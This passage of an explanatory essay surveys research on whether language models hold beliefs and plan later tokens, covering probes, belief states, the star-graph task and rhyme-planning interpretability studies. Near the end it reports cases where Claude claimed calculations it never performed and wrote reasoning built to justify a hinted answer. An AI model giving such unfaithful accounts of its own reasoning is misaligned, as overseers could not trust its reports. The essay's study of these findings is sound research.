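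Grzankowski and colleagues defend a third position, which they call modest inflationism. Inflationism is the view that at least some mental descriptions of language models are correct or appropriate. The modest version allows that models have beliefs, desires and knowledge, if these are understood in an undemanding way. On Jerry Fodor's account, for example, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and affects behaviour as beliefs normally do. Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about consciousness, and also about rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, which seem to need a richer and more integrated mind.

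Grzankowski and colleagues start from the way people already talk about models, but they expect some of that talk to be wrong. People counted kelp as a plant until biologists corrected them, and some users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, thought it understood them. The researchers also don't insist that Fodor was right about human belief, which may involve much more. They argue that his account still identifies a simple but genuinely mental kind of state, which they call "F-belief", and that a model meeting the account's conditions would have such states.

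It is hard to establish whether any model meets the conditions for having beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, small classifiers used to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes had learned to tell true statements from false ones, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They may have picked up a superficial feature, such as whether a sentence sounds like Wikipedia. The model might have beliefs that the probes missed, but at present modest inflationism's account of what would count as a belief is clearer than its evidence that models have any.

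### The thermostat

One worry is that standards this low would count a thermostat as a believer. Someone could successfully predict that it will switch the heating on when the room gets cold by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that a permissive account such as Dennett's might count even chess computers as believers.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses the thermostat to defend research on models' behaviour. A thermostat may be "just" a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature, but its response is still real and measurable. In the same way, next-token prediction explains how a model produces a pattern of behaviour without making the pattern any less real. The paper claims only that models react in a regular way, and makes no claim about cognition. The finished bill function also reacts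 in a regular way, since it raises an error whenever it receives zero people. Its five lines of code did not foresee an empty table, and any foresight would have come from the model when it wrote them.

The thermostat therefore doesn't undermine the cautious claim about better explanations, and the intentional stance can also accommodate it. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold adds nothing to "it switches on below 20 degrees". But no rule that short predicts what a language model will write, and the full arithmetic is far too long for anyone to follow. Mental words might therefore help us explain and predict a model's behavior in a way they don't for a thermostat. This is only a difference of degree, so "belief" doesn't mark a sharp line between the two.

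Modest inflationism has more trouble with the thermostat. The metal strip carries information about the temperature, and that information controls the switch. Designers built the strip for this purpose, so its reading can be wrong, for instance when a nearby lamp makes it register a cold room as warm. These are the main conditions that Millière and Buckner list for a state to represent something. But the thermostat's states don't do the other things beliefs do, such as combine with other beliefs and serve different goals at different times.

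A strict standard for belief would exclude thermostats, but it might exclude language models too. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. A looser standard would include models more easily, but it would also make thermostats harder to exclude.

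The four arguments don't establish how the check got into the bill function. Suppose two models write the same code, one because it adds such a check above any division and the other because it worked out that there might be nobody at the table. The arguments apply equally to each, since both models predict tokens, have been through post-training, can put together a coherent program, and were shaped by prediction. The arguments do show that a sceptic can't rule out the second model just by pointing out that it predicts tokens. To tell the two apart, Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled tests on new cases, and experiments that change a model's internal activity to find out what causes its answers.

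## What training on the next token requires a model to compute

Sceptics and their opponents agree that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token well, but they disagree about what the model has to compute to do that. If predicting the next token well requires information about what comes later in the text, "it only predicts the next token" is a poor reason to think that a model never looks ahead. But training may fail to produce lookahead even when a task calls for it.

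### Why the output format is not a limit

The chain rule of probability states that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens:

P(first, second, third) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first and second)

The chain rule holds for any text, including detective novels, proofs and programs that handle every edge case. A longer text only adds more factors to the product. If a perfect programmer wrote many versions of the bill function, some set of next-token probabilities would produce the same functions in the same proportions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. Writing one token at a time does not restrict which texts a model can produce, as long as the model can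 compute the right probabilities. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that a model of limited size can compute them, or that training will produce a model that does.

A familiar objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a problem with carrying out a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, and a surrounding program could check the output, go back and try again.

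### Predicting "an" takes information about the noun

Suppose a text so far reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, or "auditor" or "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2 each. The next token is the article before the noun. "Accountant" and "auditor" both take "an", so a perfect predictor must give "an" a probability of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and "a" the remaining 0.2.

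After "an", the next word can't be "bookkeeper". "Accountant" then has a probability of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, and "auditor" has 0.25. Multiplying the probability of "an" by that of "accountant" after "an" gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the original probability of "an accountant".

So a model can't predict the article well without some information about the noun. If it relied on how common the two articles are in English generally, it would favour "a" and usually be wrong. But it needs only the total probability of "an", 0.8, which it can estimate without choosing a noun. It might weigh up the three nouns, or it might have learned that "an" often follows phrases about financial records. One time in five, the program will pick "a", and "bookkeeper" will follow. The article will suit the noun even though neither the model nor the program had chosen "bookkeeper" before the article appeared. Researchers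 have run experiments on articles and rhymes to test whether real models do choose a later word first.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, applies similar reasoning to a much harder case. In a transcript somewhere on the internet, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. Predicting that answer means predicting the silent thoughts behind it. To do this for an answer nobody had given before, a model would have to reason about physics roughly as well as the professor.

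This argument is persuasive about what near-perfect prediction would require. But training only reduces a model's errors, and a model can avoid many of them by learning grammar, the style of interviews and the usual answers to common questions. We can't infer from the argument how much more than that a particular model has learned.

### Later errors train earlier computation

A transformer computes something at every position in a text, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones. When the model predicts a token badly, the training algorithm adjusts everything that contributed to the prediction, including the computation at earlier positions. A bad prediction in the last line of the bill function can therefore change how the model processes the first line. For this reason, *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* objects that the phrase makes the computation sound "last-minute".

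Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which earlier computation might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it is likely to help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that are most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later. For example, representing the fact that the bill function counts in whole cents would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict the name `total_cents` and later helps with the division. Working out at that same point how to hand out the spare cents would be pre-caching, because it doesn't help predict the next token.

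To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens could not change the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use results from earlier positions, but training doesn't shape those results to help predict later tokens. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

The first test was an artificial task in which a small model occasionally had to output a sum based on the previous ten numbers. Each number needed some awkward arithmetic, and the model could not do it all at the last moment. With ordinary training, it learned to process each number in advance, even when only 1% of positions required the sum and about 90% of the prepared values were never used. The myopic models did little better than a program that always outputs zero.

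Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary text. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured their average prediction error. The ordinary model scored 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a third model that could use only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore got nearly all the benefit of the earlier text without pre-caching, and the researchers concluded that the breadcrumbs explanation is mostly right for small language models.

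But the gap grew with model size, and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Today's leading models are far larger, and the passages in these experiments were only 64 tokens long. Large models probably prepare for later tokens more than GPT-2 did, but this experiment can't establish how much more.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied how much information about the future a model keeps. They used artificial sources of text called hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the source is in, but can assign a probability to each state and update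 these probabilities with every new token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. A model can represent a belief state whether or not it has beliefs in the philosophical sense.

Two readers can make the same prediction about the next token but different predictions about the one after it. Suppose one has received "01" and the other "10". The first knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that a 0 will follow it. The second can't tell whether the 0 just received was the random bit or the fixed 0. If it was the random bit, the next token is 0, and if it was the fixed 0, the next token is 1. These cases are equally likely, so the second reader also gives each token a probability of one half. But for the second reader, the token after that is a 1 with probability 0.75.

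If two contexts have the same next-token probabilities but differ in what follows, a model that kept only those probabilities would treat the contexts alike and make a worse prediction one token later. Shai and colleagues argue that training to predict every token well therefore favours keeping any information that will matter later. A mathematical proof supports this for networks that carry all their memory forward in a fixed internal state. The argument is less secure for transformers, because a transformer can go back to the earlier tokens and work out the difference when it becomes relevant.

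The researchers therefore trained small transformers on such sources and used probes to read their internal activity. The strongest evidence came from a source that emitted two random bits and then a third bit that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. This source has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's internal representations matched the distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. So the model had kept information about the whole future of the process, although training scored it only on the next token.

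These sources had three to five hidden states and only two or three tokens, and the experiment did not test whether the models used the information. Later work partly addresses both limitations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Probes recovered the belief states well, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced a belief state inside a model with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to fit the replacement. Inserting a random belief state did not shift the predictions in the same direction. Balcells and colleagues could not settle whether the extra information affects anything beyond the current token, because a belief state also determines the next-token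 probabilities.

Other follow-ups have tried more complicated sources. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on the joint output of two interacting agents represent a separate belief state for each agent. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers trained a model on text that looked natural but depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A probe could read the belief state from the model, though it was noisier than an ideal observer's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026) still called it an open question whether models represent belief states over the hidden variables of real language, such as what kind of conversation is going on.

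The reader who has received "01" knows a lot about the whole future without having picked out any particular continuation. Similarly, a model might represent that it is writing careful code for handling money. That would make a check for zero people more likely several lines later, even if nothing in the model represented an empty table.

### A simple task that next-token training failed to teach

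The argument so far is that a good next-token predictor needs information about later tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that training may not produce a good predictor.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead outwards from one starting point. Every point has a number. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example might look like this:

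```
Links: 50→8, 10→31, 6→22, 17→50, 8→29, 10→17, 22→45, 31→6
Start: 10    Goal: 29
Answer: 10, 17, 50, 8, 29
```

The only choice is whether to go to 17 or 31 first. Working backwards from 29 makes it easy, since only 8 leads to 29, only 50 leads to 8, and only 17 leads to 50. But the model has to write 17 first, so it must work this out before it writes any of the path.

The usual way to train a model on such answers is teacher forcing. The model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, even if the model would have written different ones. Pretraining works the same way. In this task, teacher forcing allows a shortcut. Once the model has received 17, it can find the link that begins with 17 and copy the number at the other end. It can do the same at 50 and at 8, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse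 that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut handles every step except the first, so the model has only the first step from which to learn to work backwards. If it gets any part of the backward search wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so it gets no training reward for a search that is nearly right.

The researchers trained several models on 200,000 examples each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large, on arms as long as those in the example, were typical of the failure:

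| Number of arms | Guessing | Teacher forcing | Teacherless training | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With teacher forcing, the model picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, models trained on up to ten arms nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, a network with a different design, failed the same way.

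The last two columns show the results of two changes that remove the difficulty. In teacherless training, meaningless placeholders replace the correct earlier tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked well for GPT-2 Large on many of the graphs, but smaller models mostly failed. Nearly all the models succeeded when trained to write the answer backwards, which makes every step a simple lookup. They were still predicting one token at a time, so that can't have caused the original failure. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities existed, but the original training didn't find them.

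Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent. In training, a model receives the betrayal before it has to predict the revelation, so it may learn to explain betrayals after the fact without learning to write one that sets up a revelation. They did not test this, and they say they don't know whether the failure affects ordinary text. In the bill function, `total_cents` is the token most like the first step of the path, because the division in whole cents is easy to predict once that name is there.

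### How general is the failure?

Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the result in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* and found that models also failed when they had to predict only the first step. The shortcut can't cause this failure, because there are no later steps to copy. The model lacks guidance on how to find the first step. Shuffling the links also caused part of the difficulty. When the links of each arm stayed together and the question came before the graph, the models learned the task every time.

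In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund made the task learnable with standard next-token training and the links still shuffled. One method randomly hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens, so that the model sometimes had to trace several links at once. Frydenlund considers the general claim against next-token training unfounded, or at least extremely limited. But the methods worked less well on larger graphs, so the results are better evidence that such learning is possible than that it is easy.

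Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models could learn to look without writing anything down. A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps and failed at four. The shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four points after the start, which may be why they found no success. GPT-4o reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. These gains are small for such a large increase in size. Models that learned to write out the backward search before answering solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

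The difficulty also depends on whether the model has memorised the graph or must read it in the prompt, and next-token training can succeed on a memorised version of the task. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the links of one huge star graph during training, instead of giving them a new graph in each prompt. The models could then find paths to goals whose full paths they had never been given. Their internal representations reflected how far apart points were in the whole graph, although most of those points had never appeared together.

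### Training on more than the next token

If training a model to predict one token at a time does too little to make it look ahead, training it to predict several may help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added outputs during training that predicted tokens further ahead. After training, the models wrote one token at a time as usual, without using these outputs. On star graphs with two arms, predicting one additional token during training raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

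Huang and colleagues then used a branching tree in which every step is a real choice, so the shortcut no longer works. Ordinary training began to succeed, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a standard logic puzzle, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. The researchers also looked inside small models trained on the star graph and found that multi-token training had taught the models to attend to the goal first and then trace the path back from it.

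Other changes to the objective have also worked. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models reliably solve the star graph when trained to predict tokens from many different parts of the surrounding text, not only from what comes before. The advantage may be smaller in everyday use. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the star graph an extreme case and notes that an influential form of multi-token training helped mostly with coding.

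*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared next-token with multi-token training by measuring how much a model's internal activity before it writes has in common with its activity at later tokens. Multi-token training made models only modestly less short-sighted, and the task mattered more. Models kept information about more distant tokens when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly did not when grammar alone determined the next token. Next-token training evidently can teach lookahead, but how much it teaches depends on what the training text requires and on whether there is an easier way to get the tokens right.

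### What changes with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers for being good, not for matching an existing text. *If Anyone Builds It* describes this as a change from predicting to steering. A model may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still write a different punchline, because its developers trained it not to swear.

If the people judging the answers in the financial example reward only "a bookkeeper", the probability of "an" will fall from 0.8 towards zero, even though "accountant" is still just as common in existing text.

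Reinforcement learning also removes teacher forcing, because the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones. On the star graph, a model that picks the wrong arm and follows it correctly to the end gets no reward. But a model that guesses between two arms still gets the reward half the time, and the reward doesn't show it how to search backwards. If the model can write out its reasoning first, it can get around this by writing out the backward search before it chooses a first step.

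A sceptic can correctly reply that the model still emits one token at a time, each chosen from a list of probabilities. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* answers by comparing writing to driving, where a driver makes one turn at a time but usually chooses the turns to suit a destination. The comparison shows that producing tokens in sequence is compatible with planning, though it can't show that a given model plans. After reinforcement learning, as before it, the model has to choose an article that suits a noun it hasn't written yet, so a model that has learned to answer "bookkeeper" must also have learned to write "a" first.

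## Whether models prepare later words before writing them

The finished text doesn't show whether a model had prepared "accountant" before it wrote "an". Researchers have looked for signs of this preparation in what models can write and, more recently, inside the models.

### Clues in the text

The LessWrong post in which GPT-4 failed to turn 4 into 50 usefully defines anticipation as reasoning about possible continuations while working out the next token. By this definition, a model only has to work out some aspect of the later text, and it doesn't have to stick to what it worked out. The author hoped that a clever prompt would reveal one clear case.

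Poetry seemed a promising place to look for planning, because rhyme limits a writer's options. In a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle, one line ends in "true" and the next ends in "he'll be friends with you". Few other rhymes for "true" would fit naturally after "with", which could mean that GPT-3 chose "you" in advance, but the author found another explanation. In existing poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", so it also tends to contain words that lead up to "you". A model that had learned these tendencies would write "with" because of the previous line and then "you" because of "with", without representing the end of the line beforehand. The author also noticed that the second word of a rhyming pair tended to fit the poem less well than the first, whereas a poet who had considered both words together would probably do better.

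The function puzzle is a stricter test, in which GPT-4 had to turn 4 into 50 by combining functions that square, add two and triple. The solution is to square 4, triple the result and then add two, but the notation puts the last operation first, so the model has to write "add two" before the rest. GPT-4 wrote the squaring function first, and since 50 is not a square number, no continuation could have been correct. It also failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", although it could recognise a correct unscrambling when given one. It tended to use "saw" as a verb, which left no good place for "broke".

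After finding no clear case of anticipation, the author became fairly confident that models could write sophisticated text without it. The author also acknowledged that the models might have failed for other reasons, or that the puzzles might have been too unlike their training data. The turtle poem illustrates a more general difficulty, that even a successful line of verse has two good explanations.

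### Carrot, rabbit, habit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment that could tell these explanations apart. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that Claude didn't plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word until the end of the line and only then look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

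The method breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed this activity and let Claude continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had introduced the rabbit. When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The first line was the same each time, so the tendencies that could explain the turtle poem can't explain these differences. The activity at the line break represented the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

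When the researchers injected a word into 25 other poems, Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The injection worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that some of the results may be artefacts of the tool.

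Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude's internals are not public. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for studying open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### What counts as a plan

Some researchers accept weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts a model as planning a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be read from the model's internal activity before the model writes it. By this standard, even the small model Llama 3.2 3B does limited planning.

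Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think this standard is too low. They imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information the model never uses. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't go on to write, so detecting a word inside a model doesn't mean the model will write it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also urges caution about what the mere presence of information can establish.

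The problem with counting in twos could arise in real experiments. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two open models for 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults. The models' internal activity predicted near guesses better than distant ones. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, the predictions improved as the list grew and became nearly perfect for one model. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a model settling into a plan as its own text accumulates. But a model that had fallen into a repetitive pattern would produce the same result, and the researchers did not intervene to rule this out.

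Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used probes on something closer to the bill function. They recorded the internal activity of two open models as they read, edited and tested real software, usually over dozens of steps. The probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests after edits the model had not yet made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for one model scored about 0.8 for the current program and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later. The researchers describe this as the model anticipating its future programs. A simpler possibility is that the probes detected how hard the task was, since hard tasks more often end in failing code. That would also explain why, on one of the two sets of tasks, the score was still about 0.6 at 50 steps. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown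 that the model uses this information.

A causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses a representation, by changing the model's internal activity and observing whether the output changes as predicted. Hanna and Ameisen require two such effects to call something latent planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was. The "rabbit" representation met both requirements, since suppressing it changed the last word and removed "like a".

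Injecting "green" shows that Claude can use a representation of a later word, but not that it normally does. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, because Claude had produced that representation itself and wrote something different when it was suppressed.

### Three studies of open models

The three main follow-up studies, all from 2026, seem to contradict each other.

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took lines of verse ending in one of two sounds, such as "-ing" or "-ight", and calculated the average difference between the two groups in the model's internal activity at the end of the line. They added this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity at a single token of a new poem. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When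 steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the words in between had helped, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In one example, the model was given only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the "brick" that "trick" was meant to rhyme with. All the models still produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Steering also worked on questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", changing the article as well as the noun. The researchers concluded that implicit planning, their name for latent planning, is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

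Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The sentence about the person who handles financial records comes from their study. The two smallest models always predicted "a". Only the largest reliably predicted "an" where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the noun took "a", probably because "a" is the models' default.

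Hanna and Ameisen also tested models on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. The 14-billion-parameter model managed this too. A model might get "an accountant" right without planning by treating it as one long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1". Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

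The models showed less planning when writing couplets. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. Switching to the new rhyme is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but not in ways that made it easier to reach. In most cases the model seemed to write the second line with little preparation, detect that the line was nearly over, and then retrieve the sound it had to match. The models occasionally showed signs of shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

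In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) to find where in the text information about the rhyme is located. Probes could identify the coming rhyme from the models' internal activity at the line break, and in the largest model of each family they did so clearly better there than one token later. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on two similar first lines, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied internal activity from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "fear", the copied activity must have carried the rhyme. In one successful case, the line after "fright" became "and hoped that someone would appear".

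The table gives the share of outputs that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity at one position in every layer of the model.

| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

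Gemma-3 27B was the only model that clearly used the information at the line break. Changing the activity there in just the most effective layer redirected 63% of outputs (95% interval 48% to 78%), though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The contrast with the other models is much more certain, because a second experiment with steering vectors and far more data produced the same pattern. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activity there had almost no effect, so a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information.

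Ma and Rui also tried their probes on ordinary text. The probes became less accurate with each additional token of distance, and by eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each word is. In the couplets, the probes could still predict the rhyming word fairly well, even though it came eight tokens after the line break on average. So models don't seem to routinely represent the exact words of the next sentence in advance. They might still represent something vaguer, such as its topic, which this test would miss.

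### How much of the disagreement is real

The two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, but they got the same result for Gemma3 27B.

The line break provides better evidence of preparation than the last word of the first line. If someone typed "fear" in place of "fright", any model that can rhyme would rhyme with "fear", whether it prepared the rhyme early or looked back at the word only when it needed the rhyme. If changing the model's internal activity at that word changes the rhyme, the same two explanations are possible. A line break doesn't rhyme with anything, so if the model relies on rhyme information there, it must have moved the information there before starting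 the second line. But a model that doesn't use the line break could still prepare its rhyme elsewhere, for instance at the last word.

The claim that planning is universal therefore depends on the words in between, which the studies tested differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and asked whether the second line alone hinted at the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, steered the model towards a new rhyme, and asked whether the words written under steering made that rhyme any more likely than the original words did. The first test could detect a hint too slight to make a measurable difference in the second. Such a hint could also come from a learned tendency like the one that explains the turtle poem, though this tendency would depend on a sound represented inside the model.

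Results also depend on what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning whether it represents a particular word, as Claude's features did with "rabbit", or only narrows its options to words ending in "-ight". This probably explains much of why their result differs from that of *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot line. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the researchers found no early representation of "habit" that shaped the line. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

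The results on articles are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues could shift the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by steering them, whereas small Qwen-3 models never chose "an" in the other study. Both findings can be true, because steering can make "an" more common in a model that seldom gets it right unaided. The steering vector was an average over questions whose answers take "an" or "a", so it may also have contained information about the article as well as the noun. If so, adding it would change the article directly, without planning.

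The studies give good evidence that many open models carry information about a coming rhyme and that this information affects what they write. There is much less evidence that a model picks a particular word and builds a line towards it, and most of it comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have used up easier ways of improving their predictions. That would fit the difficulties with next-token training on the star graph.

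### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in simple programming tasks, which are closer to the bill function than couplets are. They counted a case as planning only if they found a feature that pointed to a later token, and suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later token. Of 60 tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label, in some cases because the later token already appeared in the request or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

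In one of the 13, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the code needs a "1" to refer to that item. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

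Another task asked for a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula multiplies n by n + 1 and n + 2 and divides by 6. Before the model wrote the opening bracket, a feature for the "2" in "n + 2" was active, and suppressing it led to a different, incorrect method. A version of the model without instruction tuning (post-training on example instructions) also planned ahead but got the formula wrong, because it had the same feature plus one for a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct formula.

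The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models. The result for code is tentative, though, because it comes from only 24 classified tasks and one small model.

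For the bill function, the corresponding experiment would look for a feature related to dividing the bill into whole cents while the model writes `total_cents`. If suppressing that feature changed the name to `total` and removed the whole-cent division, the model would have written `total_cents` because of the division it was going to write later. If only the division changed, the model would have written `total_cents` just because it was a likely name.

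### Written reasoning as a plan

Searching for hidden plans may seem unnecessary when a model writes out its reasoning first. Before writing the bill function, it might list an empty table, a leftover cent and a negative total as cases to handle. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output.

Anthropic found cases where Claude's answer seemed to come from its written reasoning and cases where it didn't. When Claude had to calculate the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its internal activity contained the intermediate step it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted result.

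Maar and colleagues point to similar experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They interpret this as latent planning, in which the model settles on the answer first and then writes steps that lead to it. If so, written reasoning can be the result of a hidden plan rather than the plan itself. For example, a model might already be set to produce the standard bill function and then list the cases that function handles, so the list would match the code without having influenced it.

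A list can also fail to influence the code. Some systems have one model write a plan in ordinary language and another turn it into a program. According to *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), earlier studies found that the quality of such intermediate information does not always match the correctness of the code. A model might list the empty table and then omit the check for it, or write a correct check for a case that is not on the list.

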